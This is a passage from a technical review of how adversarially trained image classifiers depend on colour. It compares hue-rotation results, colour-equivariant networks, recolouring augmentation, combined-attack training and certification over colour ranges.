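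The networks that Kihara and colleagues trained provide another test of whether losing high-frequency cues makes a network rely more on colour. If so, the networks least affected by high-frequency noise should lose the most accuracy under hue rotation. Two of the networks below have not appeared earlier in this report. One imitated a teacher network trained on edge maps, and the other imitated a teacher trained on the difference between two slightly shifted greyscale versions of each image.

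| Training | Loss under high-frequency noise | Loss under hue rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Labels and greyscale-difference teacher | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Images with random noise | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Standard | 29.6 | 12.1 |
| Labels and edge-map teacher | 35.5 | 5.1 |

The adversarially trained network fits the prediction, but the other networks show no clear pattern. Training on noisy images almost halved the loss under high-frequency noise without increasing the loss under hue rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the frequency account, because Yin and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training both shift networks towards low frequencies. Either the shift has to be very large before colour reliance increases, or adversarial training has some other effect.

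### Accuracy on images reduced to their average colour

If robust networks rely more on colour, they might do better when only colour remains. Carletti and colleagues tested this by replacing every pixel with the image's average colour.

On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 labelled 8.0% of these flat images correctly, where chance is 10%. Versions adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 reached 16.7%, 15.6% and 17.6%, so the robust networks got some information about the class from average colour alone. Carletti and colleagues trained all of these networks with the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rates, which rules out some of the training differences that complicate the ImageNet comparisons.

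The standard network scored below chance. The ten classes are equally common, so giving every image the same label would score 10%. On 10,000 test images, the network gave 200 fewer correct answers than that, a gap too large to be bad luck, so the flat colours must have pushed it towards wrong classes. A flat image is so unlike a photograph that the test partly measures how well a network classifies without edges or texture. Robust networks may score higher simply because they respond less to fine detail.

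On ImageNet the effect was tiny. The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 0.1%. The two wide networks are versions of ResNet-50 with two and four times as many channels in parts of each block.

| Network | Standard | ℓ2 budget of 3 | ℓ2 budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.292 | 0.346 | 0.456 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.264 | 0.370 | 0.428 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ×2 | 0.204 | 0.398 | 0.420 |
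| Wide ResNet-50, ×4 | 0.184 | 0.446 | 0.404 |

For ResNet-50, the rise from 0.264% to 0.428% is an increase from 132 to 214 correct answers out of 50,000. Accuracy rises across designs, but average colour alone is almost useless for telling 1,000 classes apart. Robust ResNet-50s trained under ℓ∞ budgets scored between 0.314% and 0.364%, with no steady rise as the budget grew. This loosely fits what Moayeri and colleagues' analysis would predict, though the differences amount to a few dozen images.

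These results concern whether a network can classify images from colour alone, whereas hue rotation and greyscale tests concern whether it needs colour to classify them. The low ImageNet scores are therefore consistent with the much larger drops in accuracy on recoloured photographs, but they offer little support for the claim that average colour causes those drops. Blurred images that keep the layout of colours would be a more informative test, given how well networks can learn from them.

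### Units that detect colour

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to look for channels in the networks that respond to colour. The method labels each channel with the visual concept it matches best, so a channel that responds mainly to red regions gets the label "red". To find the best match, it runs the network on images in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts, including objects, textures and colours. It then measures how well the area where a channel responds strongly matches each outlined area, dividing their overlap by their combined area.

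Chen and colleagues counted 102% more colour detectors in an adversarially trained GoogLeNet than in the standard version, and 117% more in AlexNet. Texture detectors increased by 34% and 7% respectively, while object detectors fell by 20% and 28%. The increases were often larger in later layers, which are closer to the final decision. The remaining object detectors tended to respond to simpler things. The robust AlexNet, for example, gained 40 channels for sky, a large and usually smooth area of colour, and lost 30 for dogs.

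The first layer changed in the opposite direction. Many edge filters in standard networks combine several colours, whereas those in the robust networks were smoother and often black and white. The two changes are compatible, because a network could find outlines mainly from light and dark while using other channels to register the colour of whole regions. Using the colour of whole regions would also help it resist perturbations within the norm ball, which cannot easily alter large areas of colour.

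Still, the number of colour detectors does not measure how much a network depends on them. Chen and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images also had more colour and texture detectors than the standard version, even though colour was a poor guide to the class in its training images.

Measuring how much a classifier depends on its colour detectors would require switching them off. Chen and colleagues set each channel to zero in turn, but recorded only how this affected shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images. A more direct test would switch off all the colour detectors together and measure accuracy on ordinary and hue-rotated photographs. If these detectors cause a robust network's extra loss of accuracy on the rotated photographs, the gap between the two accuracies should narrow.

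### Other explanations for the colour losses

Carletti and colleagues attribute robust networks' use of colour to a loss of effective capacity. They found that robust networks have more channels that respond across almost the entire image for every input, and more that nearly duplicate one another. With fewer distinct channels, they argue, a robust network has difficulty representing complex concepts and relies instead on simple features such as colour.

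Two results from the same paper fit this explanation badly. If lack of capacity were the cause, adversarial training should raise accuracy on flat images less in wider networks. With a budget of 3, it raised accuracy by 0.106 points in ResNet-50, 0.194 in the version twice as wide and 0.262 in the version four times as wide. With a budget of 5, the gains were 0.164, 0.216 and 0.220. The gains are small and the test is unusual, but at both budgets they increased with width.

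The other result comes from retraining only the last layer of each robust network on unaltered images. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while accuracy under attack fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. The network therefore contained useful information that its original last layer did not use. This fits the explanation that adversarial training discourages fragile cues better than the explanation that the network has no room for them. Hue rotation tests on the retrained networks would show whether using that information makes them less dependent on colour.

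Kihara and colleagues offer two explanations for their robust network's large loss under hue rotation. One is that hue rotation changes the whole image in a way that the attacks used in training do not. The other is that a network that makes less use of fine texture may rely more on the remaining colour cues.

Some property of hue rotation itself must help explain why a robust network loses more accuracy under it than a standard network does. Hue rotation lies outside the threat model, but that explains only why adversarial training gives no protection. Its distance from the ball of perturbations used in training cannot be the whole reason either, since the same robust network withstood strong high-frequency noise.

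That property could be its effect on brightness contrast. Robust networks can do very badly on low-contrast images. In Chen and colleagues' distortion tests, the standard ResNet-50 was 61.5% accurate after contrast was reduced, while the robust one was 3.4% accurate. Adversarial training may explain this if it teaches a network to disregard small differences. Reducing contrast to a tenth shrinks a brightness difference of 43 steps at an edge to about 4, which an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could erase. A hue rotation can also weaken the brightness contrast along an outline.

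The low-contrast results are also evidence against a simple version of the colour explanation, in which the network relies mainly on an image's average colour. The test pulls every pixel towards that average without changing it, so such a network should have kept more than 3.4% accuracy.

But contrast does not easily explain the greyscale results. Greyscale conversion preserves luma, so edges between light and dark stay equally strong in luma. Yet Kihara and colleagues' robust network lost about five points more than the standard one on greyscale images. The conversion does change the contrast within each channel, which could affect a unit that responds mainly to red. Even so, this result is the best evidence in these studies that removing colour itself causes some of the damage.

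Its one serious weakness is that only the standard network had trained with RandAugment, which could account for some or all of the extra five points. If Carletti and colleagues used the same augmentation for all their networks, differences in augmentation cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results on flat images, but those results are weak evidence about large recolourings.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

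A useful test would be to compare standard and robust networks trained for the same time and with the same augmentation. If the robust networks' extra loss on recoloured images vanished, weaker augmentation or shorter training would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison at several widths would test the capacity explanation, which predicts that the extra loss shrinks as networks get wider.

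Researchers could separate the effects of colour and brightness by changing hue at fixed lightness in one set of images and lowering the contrast of greyscale copies in another. A network that depends on colour should lose accuracy on the first set, while one that is sensitive only to brightness contrast should lose accuracy mainly on the second.

Rotating hue by 120° or 240° can also help, because it leaves the plain average of a pixel's three channels unchanged. A black-and-white edge filter that weights the channels equally then gives exactly the same response, so an extra loss at exactly 120° would have to come from units that treat the channels differently. Other angles may change the filter's response. For example, rotating (200, 50, 50) by 60° gives (200, 200, 50), which raises the average from 100 to 150. Kihara and colleagues rotated hue in steps of 36°, which skips both 120° and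 240°.

None of these tests would show that adversarial training creates the dependence on colour. To test that, researchers could add a colour cue of known size to the training images. For example, they might add a faint class-specific tint to 80% of the images in each class, train standard and robust networks on them, and then swap the tints between classes at test time. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker could cancel a tint of 4/255 but not one of 40/255. If the argument from the norm ball is right, adversarial training should make a network rely less than a standard one on the weaker tint and more on the stronger tint. If adversarial training changed reliance on both tints in the same way, the size of the ball would not explain the effect.

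## Methods for making classifiers withstand colour changes

The simplest way to make a classifier less dependent on colour is to train it on objects in many colours. This works well for standard networks, at least against the colour changes used in training. Other methods remove colour, build colour symmetry into the network, or widen the attack used in adversarial training. A few researchers try to prove that no colour change within a given range can alter the label.

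### Training on recoloured images

Hosseini and Poovendran retrained VGG16 on original and colour-shifted CIFAR-10 images. They drew each hue shift from the whole colour circle and each saturation shift from the range −1 to 1, and kept the correct labels. Retraining raised accuracy under their search for a harmful colour shift from 5.7% to 69.1%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 93.6% to 89.9%.

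The search still found errors for many images, probably in part because training used random shifts while the search looks for harmful ones. Half of the random saturation shifts were larger than 0.5, which is enough to merge some colours and erase boundaries. Training on these damaged images may explain some of the lost accuracy on clean images.

Milder recolouring reduces accuracy less. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) tested colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of training images, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image but does not rotate hue. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, then average accuracy over hue shifts from −180° to 180°. Flowers-102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

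| Training | CIFAR-10 | Flowers-102 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7 / 85.3 | 66.8 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 54.7 |
| AugMix | 94.1 / 88.0 | 75.5 / 16.0 | – |
| Colour jitter | 93.0 / 92.9 | 68.8 / 68.4 | 69.4 / 67.1 |

Jitter almost eliminated the drop in accuracy under hue shifts on CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102, and cut it from 15.0 to 2.3 percentage points on ImageNet. AugMix raised accuracy on clean Flowers-102 images by almost nine points but barely raised it on hue-shifted ones.

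This suggests that networks learn to ignore the particular changes they see in training. Hosseini and Poovendran warned that their retrained network was probably still vulnerable to other changes that preserve content. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested jitter on images with luminance reduced by 0.5. Jitter lowered the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 69.4% to 59.2%, but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 36.8% to 63.6%.

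None of these networks trained on jittered or recoloured images also had adversarial training, so the results do not show how much a robust classifier would gain. Rotating the hue of each training image by a random angle before the PGD attack would test this with almost no extra computation.

### Removing colour before classification

Converting every image to greyscale gave a CIFAR-10 network little protection against recolouring. Laidlaw and Feizi trained the network on greyscale images and attacked it with ReColorAdv, their bounded colour attack. Its accuracy under attack was 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for a network trained on colour images. Greyscale conversion also reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 92.2% to 88.3%.

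Greyscale conversion failed as a defence because ReColorAdv can also change lightness, which the conversion preserves. Adversarial training against ReColorAdv also worked less well in greyscale: the greyscale network scored 38.9% under the attack, compared with 45.8% for one trained in colour. Greyscale conversion fully protects only against changes that leave the greyscale image the same, and a hue rotation usually alters it.

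Kihara and colleagues weakened colour reliance less directly, through knowledge distillation. Their student networks learned from the correct labels and from the class probabilities of a teacher network:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\,T^2\,L_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2,\; T = 3$$

The second term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Dividing the class scores by T before turning them into probabilities makes the probabilities more even, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher gives relatively high probabilities. The students still classify ordinary colour photographs. Each hue figure below is an average over ten angles, including 0°.

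| Teacher's input | Original images | Greyscale | Hue rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.9 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| Colour photographs | 74.7 | 63.0 | – |
| Greyscale photographs | 74.6 | 69.5 | – |
| Edge maps | 71.1 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
| Event-camera recordings | 69.7 | 64.6 | 65.4 |

Imitating a teacher given colour images made little difference, so the gains must depend on the teacher's input. The student with the greyscale teacher did best on greyscale images and lost no clean accuracy. However, the imitation step appears to have included greyscale images in the student's own training, so it may have learned directly from them as well as from the teacher. Kihara and colleagues show its accuracy under hue rotation only in a plot, and describe it as less sensitive to hue than the standard network but no less sensitive than the event-taught student.

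This student also helps to distinguish losses caused by reliance on colour from losses caused by missing information. It lost 5.1 points without colour, while the standard network lost 11.5. More than half of the standard network's loss was therefore avoidable, since a network of the same design could recognise many of those images in greyscale.

The edge-taught and event-taught students gained about four points of accuracy under hue rotation but lost 2.8 and 4.2 points, respectively, on clean images. When Kihara and colleagues retrained the standard and event-taught networks with a stronger recipe, the event-taught student was only 1.8 points more accurate than the standard network under the nine true rotations, and 5.1 points less accurate on clean images. Each distillation run took about 1.5 days on eight A100 processors, compared with 0.6 days for standard training.

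Colour jitter seems the better choice for anyone concerned only with hue. Jittered networks lost 2.3 points under hue shifts in the ImageNet test by Lengyel and colleagues, while the edge-taught student lost about 5 in its own study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and test angles. Distillation from event data had other benefits, such as better resistance to fine-grained noise, but it is no substitute for adversarial training. The event-taught student withstood pixel attacks of up to 1/255 better than the standard network, but this advantage disappeared under the stronger recipe.

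### Colour-equivariant networks

A network can also treat colours alike without discarding them. A layer Φ is equivariant to a change T if changing its input changes its output in a predictable way:

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

If T′ leaves the output unchanged, the layer is invariant and responds identically to a red car and a green one. An equivariant layer produces the same pattern for both cars but stores it in a different place for each colour, so later layers can still distinguish the colours.

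Lengyel and colleagues achieved this by using every first-layer filter in several colour versions. Their main networks use three, each rotated by 120°. Suppose one filter subtracts green from red, with weights (1, −1, 0). Its other versions subtract blue from green and red from blue. Their responses to two pixels are:

| Filter weights | Red pixel (200, 50, 50) | Green pixel (50, 200, 50) |
|---|---|---|
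| (1, −1, 0) | 150 | −150 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 150 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −150 | 0 |

Rotating the pixel's hue moves each response down one row and the last response to the top. Later layers use the same spatial filters for all three versions, so what the network learns about the shape of red cars also applies to green ones. Taking the largest of the three responses, which is 150 for both pixels, makes the network invariant to this rotation from that layer on.

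On most datasets, the best networks kept the colour versions separate for only the first one or two of their four stages. The next table shows networks with two such stages. It also includes CIConv, a layer that Lengyel and others had earlier designed to make features invariant to colour changes. As before, each pair gives accuracy on original images, then on hue-shifted ones.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Flowers-102 | ImageNet |
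|---|---|---|---|
| CIConv | 75.3 / 74.9 | 68.7 / 59.0 | 65.8 / 64.6 |
| Equivariant | 93.9 / 91.4 | 68.4 / 33.3 | 70.0 / 62.3 |
| Equivariant, with jitter | 93.9 / 93.8 | 71.7 / 71.4 | 69.4 / 68.7 |

Equivariance alone protected less than jitter, which reached 67.1% accuracy on hue-shifted ImageNet images. The three colour versions do not cover the hue angles between them, and accuracy on Flowers-102 peaked at −120°, 0° and 120°. Equivariance and jitter together did better than either alone on all three hue-shifted datasets.

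The rotations are also imperfect. Lengyel and colleagues rotate colours around the line of greys in RGB space, which matches an HSV hue rotation exactly only at multiples of 120°. At 60°, their method turns the red pixel (200, 50, 50) into (150, 150, 0), while an HSV rotation gives (200, 200, 50). Their method would turn pure red into (170, 170, −85), but standard RGB images can't store negative values, so the software has to clip the −85 to 0.

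The extra versions take more computation. With n colour versions and filters k pixels wide, the number of multiplications per layer grows by a factor of n²/k² + n if the number of channels stays the same. For three versions and 3 × 3 filters, the factor is four. Lengyel and colleagues reduced the number of channels so that the network had about as many weights as a standard one. When they used equivariant layers throughout, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.7% to 66.9%.

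*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extended the approach to saturation. Its networks did better than those of Lengyel and colleagues on all six natural-image datasets tested, and were competitive with an ordinary ResNet. The networks' internal responses could also be used to sort CIFAR-10 cars by hue, which shows that they kept colour information.

Saturation is harder to handle than hue because it has a minimum and a maximum, while hue is circular. Adding a fixed amount pushes some pixels past the maximum, and clipping them destroys information. Yang and colleagues avoid clipping by placing saturation on a circle, where an angle θ stands for a saturation of 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving around the circle never leaves the valid range, and the network can always reverse the move.

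Yang and colleagues call the result perfect equivariance, but it applies to moves around this circle, not to ordinary saturation shifts. For example, a 90° move changes a saturation of 0.5 to 1 and a saturation of 0.75 to about 0.93, so the less saturated colour becomes the more saturated one. Adding the same amount to both saturations could not reverse their order.

The networks nevertheless did well on some ordinary shifts. On CIFAR-10 images with reduced luminance, a luminance-equivariant version misclassified 25.3%, compared with 36.8% for the standard ResNet. A hue-equivariant version misclassified 39.8% of the same images, so protection against hue changes did not extend to luminance changes. The method did not always outperform augmentation. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, its best version misclassified 40.0% of images with reduced saturation, while an ordinary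 ResNet trained with AugMix misclassified 35.5%.

The choice of symmetry affected error rates on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. Saturation varies unevenly across the collection. The standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 12.1% for the saturation-equivariant version and 20.0% for a version equivariant to hue, saturation and luminance. All of these networks had about the same number of weights, so those that handled more symmetries had fewer distinct filters.

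### When colour invariance discards useful information

Lengyel and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained networks to classify both the digit and its colour. This gave 30 classes, some with far fewer training examples than others. A standard network scored 71.6%, an equivariant one 91.4% and a network given greyscale images 24.2%. Even a network that recognised every digit but guessed the colour would score only about 33%.

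In another test, each digit had a typical hue, and individual examples varied around it. The equivariant network did better than the invariant one when the standard deviation of the hues was small. At standard deviations of 48° or more, the invariant network did better, because colour no longer helped and keeping track of it used up capacity.

The pattern is less clear for natural images. CIConv lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 18 points, but Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale conversion lowered it by only 3.9, so missing colour probably doesn't explain most of CIConv's loss. On Flowers-102, where colour helps distinguish species, both CIConv and jitter slightly raised clean accuracy.

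Removing colour is most clearly harmful when colour defines the class, as with ripe and unripe fruit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even equivariant networks, which can keep colour, may do slightly worse when colours hardly vary between training and use.

### Adversarial training against a wider range of changes

Adversarial training can also use attacks other than norm-bounded ones. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi limited the training attack by LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images, instead of by pixel distance. They left out the weights fitted to human judgements and used the network's normalised responses φ directly:

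$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

During training, the attack searches within a set distance of the original image for the image that most increases the classifier's loss. The researchers then tested the classifier on five attacks it had not trained on: ℓ2 perturbations, ℓ∞ perturbations, small spatial distortions, changes to JPEG compression data, and ReColorAdv. An image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five.

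On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy against the five attacks combined, compared with 12.3% for training against ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for training against ℓ∞ attacks. These combined figures do not show how much of the gain came from resisting recolouring. The researchers' strongest perceptual attack still reduced the most robust classifier in their study to 2.4% accuracy.

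Perceptual training targets changes that people cannot notice, so in principle it offers no protection against turning a red car green. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) tested it against an attack that combines larger changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Under this attack, two perceptually trained networks had accuracies of 17.5% and 12.2% on CIFAR-10. A network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 21.3%, and a standard one scored 44.2%.

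Hsiung and colleagues then trained classifiers on such combinations. Each change has one adjustable number, such as the hue angle, and the attack uses projected gradient descent to search for the most harmful value within a permitted range. The attack can also include pixel changes within an ℓ∞ bound as a sixth component.

The order of the changes affects the resulting image. Brightening a pixel value of 0.8 by 0.3, clipping it to 1 and then halving it with a contrast change gives 0.5. Halving it first and then brightening it gives 0.7. The full attack therefore also searches for the most harmful order. On CIFAR-10, the five changes reduced the standard network's accuracy to 59.7% in random order and 44.2% in the order found by the search.

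The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Combined" training includes all six changes.

| Training | Clean | Hue attack | Five changes | Five changes and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 50.9 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 62.4 | 38.1 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Combined | 60.0 | 51.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, combined training raised accuracy under the hue attack by about 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. However, the combined network only matched the standard network's accuracy under the attack. It kept 85% of its clean accuracy, while the standard network kept 67% and the ℓ∞-trained network kept 61%.

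The paper's formula complicates the hue result because it clips hue at the end of its scale instead of continuing around the colour circle. If the software does the same, a large shift would turn several different hues red, which can erase boundaries.

Combined training also takes a lot of computation. Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet network took about three days to train on 64 V100 processors. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from networks that already had ℓ∞ adversarial training.

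A hand-written formula cannot describe every natural change. Robey's thesis instead uses learned "models of natural variation". A neural network G learns from example photographs how to change an image's conditions, such as turning a clear scene into a hazy one. A short code δ controls the change, and the classifier trains against the most harmful code:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(\theta, G(x,\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

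This method can cover changes in colour, light and weather that occur together. However, it requires example images of the change, and if G alters the object itself, the classifier trains on an image with the wrong label. The thesis also tests whether a model learned on one dataset can be reused on another, which would reduce the need for new examples.

### Trade-offs and tests on unseen attacks

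Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied training against several kinds of perturbation in 2019. According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, this training generally gives less protection against each kind than training against that kind alone.

This trade-off could arise because cues that withstand one attack fail under the other. Small pixel changes mainly disrupt faint textures, while hue rotation alters average colour, so a classifier needs a third cue, such as a bold outline, to withstand both.

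Laidlaw and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 do not always follow this pattern. They trained a separate network against each attack or combination of attacks. "Colour" is the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv, and "pixel" is an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Trained against | Clean | Colour attack | Pixel attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
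| Pixel | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| Colour and pixel | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Training against both attacks gave worse protection than training against pixel changes alone, even when the test used both. A trade-off cannot fully explain this, because the network trained against pixel changes alone did better on all three tests. The network trained against both attacks had high accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that its training did not make it robust enough, perhaps because the joint attack was hard to optimise. In the same study, training against pixel changes and spatial distortions raised accuracy under the pixel attack to 35.4%, so adding another kind of change to training does not always reduce protection.

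Pixel training also protected better against recolouring than colour training did. This applies only to ReColorAdv's small colour changes.

Testing a defence only on the attacks used to train it can make it look more general than it is. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), by Daniel Kang and colleagues, addresses this by using adversarial versions of changes such as fog, snow and JPEG compression. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* cites this research as evidence that defences do not usually generalise well to attacks they were not trained on.

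Perceptual training passed a test of this kind, but only for small changes. In the main results for combined training, Hsiung and colleagues tested against the same six changes they had used in training. Natural Color Fool, which takes colours from other photographs, would be a harder test because no single hue or saturation shift can reproduce its changes.

A classifier's rank under pixel attacks is a weak guide to its rank under combined attacks. Hsiung and colleagues compared how the ten best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench ranked under AutoAttack and under combined attacks. The rank correlations were 0.36 and 0.38, although ten networks are too few for a precise estimate.

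### Certification over ranges of colour

Certification aims to prove that no change in a given range can alter the label, something a failed attack cannot prove. It is more practical for colour shifts than for pixel changes because colour shifts have few parameters. Hue rotation, for example, has only one, the angle, so all hue rotations of an image lie along a single closed loop.

If a method can prove that the label stays the same within a small ℓ2 ball around each tested image, the balls can cover the whole loop of images produced by a full hue rotation. Testing a few angles without such a proof is not enough, since the label might change between them. Only one channel of each pixel changes at a time during the rotation, and each degree moves it by 1/60 of the gap between the pixel's largest and smallest channel values.

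Take a 32 × 32 image made entirely of the red pixel (200, 50, 50). The gap is 150, so one channel moves by 2.5 steps per degree, and the whole image moves by an ℓ2 distance of

$$\sqrt{1024} \times \frac{2.5}{255} \approx 0.31$$

A certified ball of radius 0.5 covers about 1.6° in each direction, so 113 evenly spaced images cover the full circle. If the classifier labels all 113 correctly and its label is proven constant within each ball, no hue rotation can make it misclassify this image. Duller images need fewer checks. If saturation can also vary, the possible images form a surface instead of a loop, and each additional setting multiplies the number of checks.

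The difficult part is proving that the label stays the same within each ball. Adversarial training alone does not prove this, and a classifier that depends on colour would still fail at some angles. Hsiung and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jeet Mohapatra and others that certifies networks against semantic changes. A chapter of Robey's thesis covers certification against real-world changes and gives verified ranges for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

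Equivariant networks offer an exact guarantee without any search, but only for a few hue rotations. Lengyel and colleagues prove that rotating the hue of the input only reorders the responses of the network's colour versions, if no pixel value needs clipping. With three versions, rotations of 120° and 240° swap the red, green and blue channels, so clipping never occurs. If the network then takes the largest response across the versions, its label cannot change at either angle. The guarantee does not cover the angles in between, and an image that the network mislabels in its original colours will stay mislabelled at 120° and 240°.
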